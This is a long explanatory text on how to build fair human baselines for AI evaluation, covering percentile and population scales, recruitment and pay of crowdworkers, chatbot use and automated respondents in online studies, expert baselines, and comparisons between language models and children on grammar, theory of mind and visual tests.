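Researchers would test a system on several held-out tasks for each faculty, kept private so that the system could not have seen them before. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education (high school in the US). They would then report the percentage of these people whom the system outperforms on each faculty, giving a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, instead of a single verdict.

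Burnell and colleagues chose educated adults because many real situations call for knowledge that people develop by adulthood and improve through schooling. This is a sensible standard for a general-purpose assistant. It is above the average for all adults but far below the level of specialists, so a system could rank above most of the sample in reasoning and still be a poor engineer. They accept that anyone who deploys a system must also test it on the work it will do. They also leave open whether the sample should represent one country or the whole world, a choice that would change the percentiles.

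A profile that puts a system above the median in all ten faculties doesn't show that the system matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, although Burnell and colleagues say it does. Suppose half the people reason well and remember badly, and the other half do the reverse. A system slightly above the median in both would beat half the people at each, but every person would be better than it at one or the other.

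The problem is smaller at high percentiles. If a system reaches the 99th percentile in each of the ten faculties, at most 1% of people beat it in any given one. At most 10% therefore beat it in at least one faculty, so the system matches or beats at least 90% of the sample in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring it to equal the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to state.

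### A scale for the whole world's population

Percentiles squeeze large differences together at the top. The 99th and 99.99th percentiles are less than one point apart, but the first leaves one person in 100 ahead and the second only one in 10,000. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a scale that spreads these cases out. It starts from the questions, and places each one by how many of the world's people could answer it:

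L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population who would succeed, L is the question's level, and B is the factor by which p falls with each level. If B is 10 and 1% of people would succeed, then p is 0.01, or 10 to the power of −2, so L is 2. A question that 10% could answer is at level 1, one that 0.1% could answer is at level 3, and one that everyone could answer is at level 0.

With questions placed this way, researchers could describe the level a system can handle on each of 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, even on a benchmark that no person has taken. A language model rates each question on each demand, following written rules. Romero and colleagues then estimated B for different demands and got values from about 1.3 to 32. Under the formula, about one person in 1,000 would reach level 2 when B is 32, but 39%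 would when B is 1.6. Without correcting for B, the same level on two scales could therefore represent very different shares of people.

The weak point is p, because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues collected published results from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study, then asked language models to estimate how everyone else would do. In one example, 19% of the 15-year-olds tested in an international survey solved a problem about walking speed. The prompt described these pupils and asked what percentage of all people would solve it, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and forgetting.

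To check the method, the researchers gave models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or one country's pupils, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which they already knew. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the estimates were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were wrong by 12 to 16 points. Assuming that the whole group would do as well as the subgroup gave an average error of about 13 points on TIMSS, so three of the five models did worse than making no adjustment. This comparison is rough because the two calculations covered different numbers of countries, but all five models were also worse at ranking the questions by difficulty.

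The TIMSS errors differed between groups of countries. The correlation between estimated and actual results was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02, or essentially none, in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this difference as a useful measure of cultural distance. But it is a serious fault in a scale meant to represent the whole world, because most people live outside the countries where the estimates work best.

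Even the good ICAR result is limited evidence. One of its main samples had an average age of 26, and about three-quarters of participants lived in the United States. Estimating that sample's results from part of it is much easier than estimating how people who never went to school would do.

Small errors also matter most for the hardest questions. If the true share is 60% and a model estimates 56%, the level rises only from 0.22 to 0.25. If the true share is 1% and the model estimates 5%, also 4 points off, the level falls from 2 to 1.3. With an error of 12 points, it falls to 0.9. The average errors cover questions of all difficulties, so errors on very hard ones may be smaller. But claims that a system exceeds nearly everyone depend on these very hard questions, and the check provides little evidence about the errors on them.

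Even with better estimates, the reference population still has to be chosen. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the world's population includes babies and people in cognitive decline, which may make "human-level" easier to reach than a standard based on healthy, educated adults. Suppose 10% of educated adults can answer a question, they make up 40% of the world's population, and nobody else can answer it. With B at 10, the question is at level 1 for educated adults and level 1.4 for the world. Romero and colleagues reply that the reference population only fixes the units, as with the metre, and that any group can then be placed on the scale. That works for ranking groups and systems against each other, but the level that counts as "human" still depends on the reference population.

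## Recruiting, preparing and paying the people tested

Two samples from the same population can score quite differently if one practises first and the other rushes because the pay is low. Anyone who reports a human baseline therefore has to say who was tested and how those people were recruited, trained and paid.

In the procedure Cowley and colleagues set out, researchers first list what the task demands of people, such as memory or concentration, and what people bring to it that the machine lacks, such as the ability to read. They give people and the machine the same questions, or at least questions of the same type and difficulty. They run a small pilot to check whether people understand the instructions, how tiring the task is and whether the pay is fair. In the main study, each person gets the questions in a random order, so that practice and tiredness don't always affect the same questions.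 Researchers mix in some very easy questions to catch people who aren't paying attention, and they ask about age, background and experience with the task. The researchers themselves shouldn't take part, because they have their own ideas about how to do the task.

### A demonstration with unfamiliar objects

Cowley and colleagues tried the procedure on one-shot learning, learning to recognise a new kind of object from a single example. They used computer-generated objects unlike anything in the real world and labelled them with letters, so that nobody could rely on familiar shapes or names. Participants studied five classes of object, with five pictures of each, and then saw one picture from a new class. On each of the next six screens, they decided which class another object belonged to. The researchers provided blurred pictures of the earlier objects as reminders, because they wanted to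 test learning rather than memory.

The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and had never done any of the laboratory's tasks. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so the team used the pilot to set a rate that came to roughly $15 an hour. Data-quality checks left 134 people. The 200 trials were 45% easy, 45% hard and 10% attention checks, and 50 different people answered each trial. The algorithm was a neural network, pretrained on everyday photographs, that labelled an object by finding the stored pictures most similar to it.

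| Examples of the class | Difficulty | People correct | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Easy | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Five | Hard | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| One | Easy | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| One | Hard | 70.4% | 36.7% |

People did about as well with one example as with five. The algorithm beat them on the hard trials when it had five examples, but did far worse with one. Cowley and colleagues blame the imbalance between classes, because an object from the new class had only one stored picture to match, while each of the other classes had five. The result is good evidence that people can do this task, but weak evidence about neural networks in general, since a better labelling rule might have closed much of the gap. People may also have matched objects directly against the blurred reminders, although they were instructed not to.

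### Practice, feedback and pay

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), an influential early human baseline for language models, gave people very little practice. It tested crowdworkers on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks that preceded SuperGLUE. Workers got brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, and could continue if they got at least 65% of the examples right. The pass mark was low because workers could look at the answers and then change their own, so a higher one would have proved little. Five workers then answered each test question, and the majority answer counted. People averaged 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model.

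The models did better than people on three of the nine tasks. One was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. The best model was right 89.6% of the time and people 80.4%, but the model had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official answers, so some of the people's "mistakes" may have come from applying a reasonable definition that differed from the answer key's. When the researchers trained an older model, BERT, on only 1,000 pairs, still 50 times as many examples as the people had, its score fell from 89.3% to 77.8%, below the human score.

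Longer training mattered on another task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the best model scored 65.4 and the crowdworkers, who had 20 practice examples, scored 66.4. Linguistics PhD students, who had years of training, scored 71.3 in an earlier study, about six points above the model, though on a smaller sample of sentences.

*SuperGLUE* (2019) was stricter and admitted only workers who scored at or above the median during training. This removes careless people but also careful people who find the task hard, so the human baseline describes roughly the better half of the workers who tried. An attention test that doesn't depend on skill at the task would avoid this.

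SuperGLUE's workers also earned more, an average of $23.75 an hour throughout. GLUE's workers earned about $17 an hour in the main task but only $7.60 in training, which gave them a reason to rush through it. Neither study compared different rates of pay, so we can't tell how much pay affected the scores.

People's scores also depend on what they think the researchers want. Earlier studies had found that language models often do well even when their instructions are irrelevant or misleading, and critics took this as a sign that models don't use instructions as people do. Two of those critics later helped test how people respond to such instructions, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). The study used pairs of texts, where the usual task is to say whether the second follows from the first. Some instructions asked for this, while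 others asked a different question, such as whether the two texts meant the same thing. The team chose pairs for which the two questions had opposite answers.

People generally answered the question they were given. Two open models trained to follow instructions often answered the usual question instead, while GPT-4 behaved more like people, though inconsistently. But when the instruction was an irrelevant remark about Middle English grammar, people also answered the usual question and got 79% right, within the models' range of 67% to 83%. The critics had been correct about misleading instructions, but wrong to think that only machines answer the usual question when the instruction is irrelevant.

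Webson and colleagues paid participants 50 cents plus 10 cents for each correct answer, but some still rushed. The researchers excluded 93 of the 597 participants for finishing all five questions in under about 33 seconds. When they included these people, the scores for every kind of instruction moved towards 50%, the score expected from guessing. Careless participants can therefore hide real differences between conditions as well as lower the average.

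Feedback can change the task. In a pilot with a few undergraduates, one student was told to look for paraphrases, but the feedback marked each answer by whether the second text followed from the first. The student soon worked out the hidden rule and switched to it. Another student with the same instructions but no feedback kept looking for paraphrases. If a model's instructions include examples with answers, people need the same examples, or they may lose marks for not guessing the rule.

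People who often take part in language research may have learned which question these studies usually ask. In another pilot, Webson and colleagues kept only the 29 people who said they had never done a task for language research, and compared them with 67 people from an earlier, unfiltered pilot. The newcomers followed instructions more closely. They answered the usual question correctly more often when the instructions asked for it, and much less often when the instructions asked for something else. The regulars' experience could explain the difference, but the samples were small and came from separate pilots. The team called the result inconclusive and let regulars into the main study. Asking about earlier participation takes almost no effort, and it lets researchers report scores with and without the regulars.

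Fatigue is easier to check. If each person gets the questions in a different order, researchers can compare accuracy early and late in the session. Cowley and colleagues limited the number of trials and asked participants how much mental effort the task took. The spread of answers suggested that the task was neither trivial nor exhausting.

### When participants use AI

A human baseline is misleading if some of the answers come from a chatbot. Suppose people score 60% on a test without help and a chatbot scores 95%. The human baseline rises only to about 60.4% if the chatbot answers for 1% of the participants, but to 70.5% if it answers for 30%.

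In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West gave the first warning that people paid to do a task might use a chatbot, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written before ChatGPT existed. It flagged 33% to 46% of the workers' summaries as ChatGPT's, depending on the confidence threshold. It flagged none of the five that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests that it rarely mistook human writing for ChatGPT's. But there were only 46 summaries, and chatbots can summarise in seconds, so workers may use them less for other tasks.

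Later estimates of how many participants use AI vary widely between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform geared towards academic research (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Based on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions, they suspected 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants and 8% of those on Prolific of using AI, but they had no independent way to confirm this.

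Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to 712,930 pieces of work they had submitted. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of these, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. This is the best evidence so far about Prolific, but the 1% figure could be too low because about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not collect.

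That 1% probably understates the risk for a human baseline on a hard test, because it is an average over every kind of study, including opinion surveys that give people little reason to cheat. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and that about half of the assisted submissions involved tasks such as recalling facts or reasoning. A bonus for correct answers may encourage effort, but it also gives people a motive to ask a chatbot.

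Some participants may not be people. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) reports tests on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Automated respondents made up 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere, and most looked like old-fashioned scripted bots. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform mattered several times more than automated responses did. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 AI-completed surveys and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, but outside researchers can't check the tool.

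A second preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, is more worrying. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those failures may come from careless people, who are probably more common online than in a supervised room. The two studies' estimates of the problem conflict, but both show large differences between platforms. Mechanical Turk is now a poor choice for a human baseline.

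In the largest experiment on safeguards, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the summarising task to 720 people on Prolific under nine combinations of requests not to use language models and obstacles to using them.

| Safeguard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people directly not to use AI | Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific | Estimated use of 24.0%, compared with 27.6% without safeguards |
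| Ask, and also show the text as an image | Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific | Estimated use of 15.9% |
| Disable copying and pasting | Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk | Suspected use of at least 28%, compared with 84%, but 29% of participants gave useless answers |
| Log copying and pasting | Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk | Flagged about 90% of those who said they had used AI |
| Ask afterwards about AI use | Veselovsky and colleagues, Prolific | Only 11 of 31 almost certain users admitted it |

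Safeguards against AI use can lower the quality of honest work. Even among summaries the classifier judged to be written by humans, those from people asked directly not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Disabling paste also removes one of the best clues that someone is using a chatbot.

Most of these methods suit written answers, but many benchmarks are multiple choice. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's own detector doesn't cover. According to the review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), AI agents can pass nearly all conventional checks, so ordinary attention questions help less than they used to. A ban also carries little threat, because researchers approved and paid for all 60 assisted submissions in which Sehgal and colleagues could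 confirm that the instructions forbade AI. For an important human baseline, supervised sessions are probably worth the extra cost, even if they mean testing fewer people.

### How much to prepare experts

Experts are scarce and expensive, so studies usually test only a few and try to get the best performance from each. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal*, which compared AI models with researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. They wrote eight research problems in AI, on topics such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model proposes an experiment, has a separate AI coding agent run it, and reads the results before choosing the next one. People and models use the same coding agent, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison.

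Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. At least two experts then attempted each problem. Like the models, they had 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip within 120 hours overall. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt at each problem became the human baseline.

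The top model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. Its advantage in final results was much smaller. Opus 5.5 improved on a naive solution by about 14% more than the best expert did. GPT-6 Astra was 1.6 times as efficient as the experts, but its interval ran from 0.77 to 3.02, so it may not have been more efficient than they were.

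Paying people to read about the subject before the test makes the conditions more realistic for a claim about how well experts do this work, because researchers normally read up on a subject before they spend weeks on it. It need not give the people an unfair advantage, since the models had trained on huge amounts of text and could search the web during the test. Preparation would set the human standard too high only if the claim were about what experts can do without warning. The reading also must not reveal the test problems, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn withheld their details.

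Taking the best attempt is harder to justify as a way to represent ordinary expert work, because it sets a standard above the typical expert whether or not anyone prepares. A model that beats this standard has probably beaten the typical expert too, but a model that falls short of it may still be as good as one. Opus 5.5 beat the best of at least two prepared experts on average, so it would presumably beat a typical one by more. Opus 4.8, an older model, reached 0.84 of the experts' efficiency and might well match a typical expert.

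The experts may have had too little preparation for briefing the coding agent. An automatic monitor rejected proposals that were too vague for the agent to carry out, and the experts had far more rejections than the leading models. Their rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing, so they were still learning to brief the agent after the test began. Rejected proposals used none of the computing budget, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard them as clear evidence that the baseline was too low. A practice problem before the test would have settled the question, and it would have added little to the 67 hours that the median expert worked.

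Nobody knows how much the reading helped, because every expert did it. A future study could assign experts at random to prepare or to start immediately, then report each group's scores.

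## Comparing AI models with children

Unlike experts, young children come to a test with almost no training, so they can help researchers learn what an ability requires. If a four-year-old can do something, neither schooling nor the trillions of words that a language model trains on can be necessary for it.

Researchers who compare models with children may want to know whether a model scores as well on a test as children of a certain age, or whether it would learn as much as a child from the same amount of experience. These questions can have different answers. A model may beat ten-year-olds at reading comprehension after training on more text than they could read in thousands of lifetimes, while a small model that learns efficiently may score below them.

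### The gap in training data

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Researchers often round this up to 100 million. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is about 150,000 tokens for each of the child's 100 million words.

The ratio is rough. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so 15 trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words, which lowers the ratio to about 110,000. Using the low estimate of 24 million words for the child then raises it to about 470,000. The gap is large under any reasonable estimate. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need about 1.6 million years to hear as many words as Llama 3 trained on.

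The ratio also counts only words. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford University, suggests three reasons why children might need so much less language than models. They may start with some concepts, they can connect words to what they see and touch, and they learn in conversation with people who respond to them.

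Counting what children see can reverse the gap. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes had sent the brain about 10^15 bytes of data, about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models. He multiplied 16,000 waking hours by about 20 million bytes a second. Most of this data is repetitive, as in Buckner's count of an infant's views of one toy, so a child doesn't get 50 times as much useful information. Nobody has a good way to convert hours of seeing into words of text, so no single ratio can describe the overall difference in experience.

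The timing of the words matters too. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes how the psychologist Chen Yu records babies and their parents in a laboratory built like an apartment, with nearly 30 cameras in its ceiling and walls. The parents wear eye trackers, and the babies wear headgear with two cameras pointing at their eyes and one pointing outwards. Recordings like these can show whether a parent names a toy just as the baby looks at it. A language model doesn't get this help from its training text, which people wrote for other readers.

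### Training models on a child's share

The most direct way to test how much the extra text matters is to train models without it. BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller category. More than half of the competition's original training text was transcribed or scripted speech. Many of the tests concern grammar, such as whether a model assigns a higher probability to "the keys are on the table" than to "the keys is on the table".

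Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning models outscored models trained on trillions of words. This result applies only to the competition's tests, and the entrants also trained their models on labelled examples for some of those tests. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by ordering the training text from easy to hard, mostly without success.

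The early rules also let models go over the same text as often as entrants liked, whereas a child hears most sentences once. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training. The winning entry learned both by predicting the next word and by filling in missing words. No entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models.

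In the 2025 competition, the organisers limited models to ten passes through the text, or a billion words in total. They also added a category in which a larger "teacher" model gives feedback. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that new model designs and training methods tended to do best, and that feedback from a teacher could produce good models. Feedback makes the learning more like a child's, but the teacher has usually trained on far more words than any child hears, and some of that extra experience may reach the learner through the feedback.

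The competitions are good evidence that a model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. They are much weaker evidence about knowledge and reasoning, which companies mainly hope to improve by training on trillions of words.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) went further and trained a neural network on one child's own experience. The child wore a head camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of recordings, about 1% of the child's waking hours, which provided 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. They trained the network to match each utterance with the frames recorded at the same moment.

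They then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the child's recordings. It picked the right picture 61.6% of the time across 22 words, whereas guessing would score 25%. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched the frames, the score fell almost to chance. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7% on the same test. The network trained on the child's recordings did much worse with unfamiliar pictures, scoring about 35% on photographs of 64 kinds of object against plain backgrounds.

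So a network can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, without any built-in knowledge of language. That weakens the argument that children must be born with such knowledge to learn their first nouns. But the network was given speech that people had already transcribed and separated into words, which is help the child didn't have. The test words were also mostly names of things that can be seen in a single frame, such as "ball", rather than words like "want". And since the child never took the test, the study can't show whether the network learned as much as the child did.

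### False beliefs and the "six-year-old" model

People who claim that a model matches children of a certain age usually compare only scores and ignore the amount of training. The best-known examples use false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can be wrong about the facts. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. Most three-year-olds say that Sam thinks the bag contains popcorn, while most five-year-olds correctly say chocolate.

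In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from November 2022 solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) by making small changes that reversed the correct answer. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average, because a model that tracked what Sam knew would not fail this way.

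Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), was much stricter. Each of its 40 tasks had eight stories. Some described a false belief, while others were close copies in which the character knew the truth. A model got credit for a task only if it got all eight right. The November 2022 model now solved only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

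The model that had matched nine-year-olds had not changed, so its fall to 20% came entirely from the new stories and scoring. The comparison between GPT-4 and six-year-olds is also uneven, because the earlier studies generally didn't require children to get eight related stories right. If GPT-4's mistakes were unrelated to each other, solving 75% of the tasks would mean getting about 96% of the individual stories right. Requiring all eight guards well against lucky guesses and shortcuts, but children would need to take the test under the same rule before anyone could assign the model an age.

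Models did better in later studies but showed different weaknesses. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints, but worse at recognising a faux pas, such as insulting some curtains without knowing that the host has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether the speaker had known, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't be sure. It did much better when they asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not. Its original failure therefore had more to do with caution than with misunderstanding the story.

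In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of gap. Most of the models they tested could tell that a shopper wouldn't know about mould inside a sealed packet, but the models were often wrong about what the shopper would do next, such as whether they would pay for it. Newer models may do better on all of these stories, but success on Ullman's versions is now weaker evidence than it would have been in 2023, because the stories have been public since then.

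### When the format hides the ability

To pass Ullman's transparent bag test, a model must understand beliefs and also infer that Sam can see through the plastic and will recognise popcorn. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) added sentences that stated this kind of inference outright, and the models then did about as well as on the original stories. The models may therefore have lacked some common sense about transparent objects rather than an understanding of beliefs. A critic could reply that someone who can't work out what Sam sees doesn't understand Sam's beliefs very well, so the conclusion depends partly on how broadly the ability is defined.

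The inference about plastic is an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of such demands by testing the same knowledge in an easier and a harder format. For reasoning problems, the model either chose between given answers or had to produce its own. For grammar, they either compared the probabilities the model gave to a correct and an incorrect sentence, or asked the model which sentence was better.

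The harder formats lowered scores on all four abilities tested: reasoning by analogy, resisting tempting wrong answers, predicting words and judging grammar. The drop was usually largest for smaller models and those with less training. Suppose a weak model could answer 70% of the questions if the format were no obstacle, but can handle the format only half the time, while a strong model could answer 90% and handles the format 95% of the time. They will score 35% and about 86%, a gap of about 51 points, although their underlying abilities differ by only 20.

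Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined many false-belief studies and found that children did better on some versions of the task, such as those where the story involved a deliberate trick. But older children still did better than younger ones on every version. Changing the format can therefore change the age at which children pass without removing the improvement with age.

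An easier format can also measure something else. Some researchers have concluded from where infants look that they understand false beliefs long before they can answer questions about them, but several attempts to replicate those results failed. Likewise, a model that gives the correct sentence a higher probability may have learned a useful pattern that it can't apply in conversation. The easier format is better for finding out whether the knowledge exists, but someone who wants to use the model as a grammar tutor needs the harder one.

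### BabyVision and its children

Auxiliary demands also affect the most prominent recent comparison with children. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test visual skills that people develop early in life, such as following a line through a tangle or spotting the odd one out. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%.

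The children took only a short version of that test, with 20 questions, in a single 45-minute class period. There were 20 children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old on the short version. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

On a 20-question test, 20 percentage points equals four questions. If we treat the questions as a random sample of all those that could have been asked, a model that gets half right has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The children's averages are uncertain for the same reason, although giving everyone the same questions makes the comparison less uncertain. Gemini's score of 49.7% is from the full test, so it should not be compared with the children's scores on the short one.

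The test may also be harder than its name suggests. Chen and colleagues say that three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly, but the three-year-olds in their study scored below a model that was 20 points behind the six-year-olds. Even the adults got 78% on questions about unfolding a cube. The questions average 26 words, so someone has to read them to a three-year-old, who then has to remember them. A low score at that age could reflect language or patience as much as vision.

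Scores have risen quickly since then. In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on the full set in November. In one condition they resized each picture to suit its level of detail, and in another they also let the model zoom in on parts of the picture while keeping the whole in view.

| Model | Original picture | Resized | Resized, with zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 74% | 81% |
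| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34% | 48% | 59% |

Resizing and zooming together closed about two-thirds of the gap between Kimi K3 and the adults, although neither adds information to the picture. Chen and colleagues had attributed the models' failures largely to their tendency to turn shapes into words. The new results suggest that much of the problem came earlier, in how the models took in the picture. Allowing models to zoom also seems fair, since a person can lean closer to the page.

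In a separate experiment, Zhan and colleagues showed Qwen rows of 6 to 20 objects and trained a simple classifier to read the number from the model's internal representation of the picture. The classifier was right every time on new pictures. The model's own answers were at least 93% correct for widely spaced objects but always wrong for the most crowded rows. The model therefore had the information it needed but failed to use it. This shows a hidden ability to count only if "counting" doesn't include using what one has seen.

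Better access to the picture doesn't remove every difference. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools for zooming in and reading exact colours, and tested it on BabyVision's 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines. Its score rose from 41% to 63%, but adults had scored 92% on the same questions. Some of the progress on BabyVision could also come from exposure to the questions, which have been public since January.

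### Why an age doesn't transfer

A developmental psychologist would hesitate to equate a model's abilities with those of a child of a particular age. *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023) discusses how the field's methods could apply to language models. In a classic false-belief test, the experimenter asks about a character's belief, but also asks where the object really is and where it was at the start. A child who gets these last two questions wrong has lost track of the story, so the answer about beliefs can't be interpreted. The same control questions work for models. The psychologist would write new stories, add versions in which the character knows the truth, and vary the answer format. For an open model, the psychologist could repeat the test at several points in training, much as studies follow children as they grow.

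A fair comparison would also need several different tests of the same ability, because children's skills develop together and a model's need not. A child who passes a false-belief test can usually also hold a conversation, find a lost shoe and guess that a friend is upset. Test scores are useful partly because they predict these other abilities. A model reaches the same score in a different way, so we can't assume it has the other abilities too. Similarly, an adult learning Norwegian may read at the level of a six-year-old Norwegian but still have an adult's abilities in other areas.

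Even the strongest models can have very uneven skills. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with published human scores on many visual tests. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than people on mathematics problems with pictures (92.5 to 78.7) but lower on counting objects (82.7 to 94.0). This combination of skills doesn't match any human age. The study includes BabyVision but combines its results with those of other tests, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra has caught up with the adults on that benchmark.

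Age is also a poor measure of a model's performance where children improve slowly. Suppose children average 40% on a test at age 3, 70% at 6, 75% at 9 and 80% at 12. A model that scores 75%, give or take 5 points, could match children anywhere from 6 to 12. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the children's scores at each age beside the model's, with margins of error for both.

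## Building tasks that need little prior knowledge

Comparisons between children and models are hard to interpret, largely because the two have learned such different things before the test. A designer can reduce this problem by building a task that is new to both. Similarly, to find out which of two cooks learns faster, someone could give them both an ingredient that neither has seen before. The cooks would still know how to use a knife, and a child and a model also bring prior knowledge to a new task. The designer therefore has to decide which knowledge to allow, and then check that the rest no longer helps.

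### A video game with the cues removed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then redrew the game several times, hiding or changing some of the visual cues each time but keeping the layout, goal and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people from Mechanical Turk played each version, and nobody told them the goal.

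| What the redrawn game hid or changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | 1.8 minutes |
| What each object was | 4.3 minutes |
| Which surfaces could hold or carry the player | 4.7 minutes |
| What each object was, using misleading pictures such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Which surfaces could hold or carry the player, and which of them were alike | 7.6 minutes |
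| What each object was, and where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these cues | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 players did. The 20-minute average for the hardest version probably understates its difficulty, because many people gave up before finishing, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to encourage them to continue.

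Dubey and colleagues tested whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at by training a program that learns by trial and error. They used smaller versions of the game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the objects' identities, their locations or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, so visual clutter is unlikely to explain people's difficulty. But the program needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its neural network, which applies the same pattern detection across the whole picture and so processes similar-looking things in similar ways. A program that supposedly starts from nothing can therefore have some prior knowledge built in.

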